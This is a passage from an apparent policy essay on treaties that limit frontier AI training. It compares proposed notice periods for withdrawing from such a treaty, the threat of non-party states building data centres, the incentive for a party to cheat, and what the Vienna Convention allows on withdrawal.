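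Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice instead, to address a different danger. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training, and that a country outside the agreement then buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If the parties had to wait a year to respond, the outsider might overtake them. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author analysed.

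The two proposals differ mostly in what they assume about countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues would deny outsiders advanced chips and use force against a dangerous project if necessary, so the parties should never need to leave quickly. Finke assumes that the parties cannot reliably stop or predict what outsiders build, and notes that the argument for a four-month withdrawal period would weaken if they could. Miotti chose six months, along with a written statement of the reasons for leaving. A treaty could also set the period at four months if inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to passing the limit, and twelve months otherwise.

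Finke also warns that a treaty that leaves too little room to exit makes violations more likely. A government that can't leave without giving up its chips may prefer to stay and cheat. But a country that left with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about seven hours, so the notice period would be nearly all the warning anyone got. Keeping inspectors at the country's data centres until its last day as a member therefore seems more important than whether the notice period lasts four months or twelve.

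States might be able to leave even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties usually bars withdrawal from such a treaty, but may allow it after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might qualify. A party may also suspend a treaty after another party's material breach. This lets a government respond quickly to cheating, but a dishonest government could also use it to escape its obligations by making the accusation first. With only the United States and China on the Council, no common body could determine which of them was lying.
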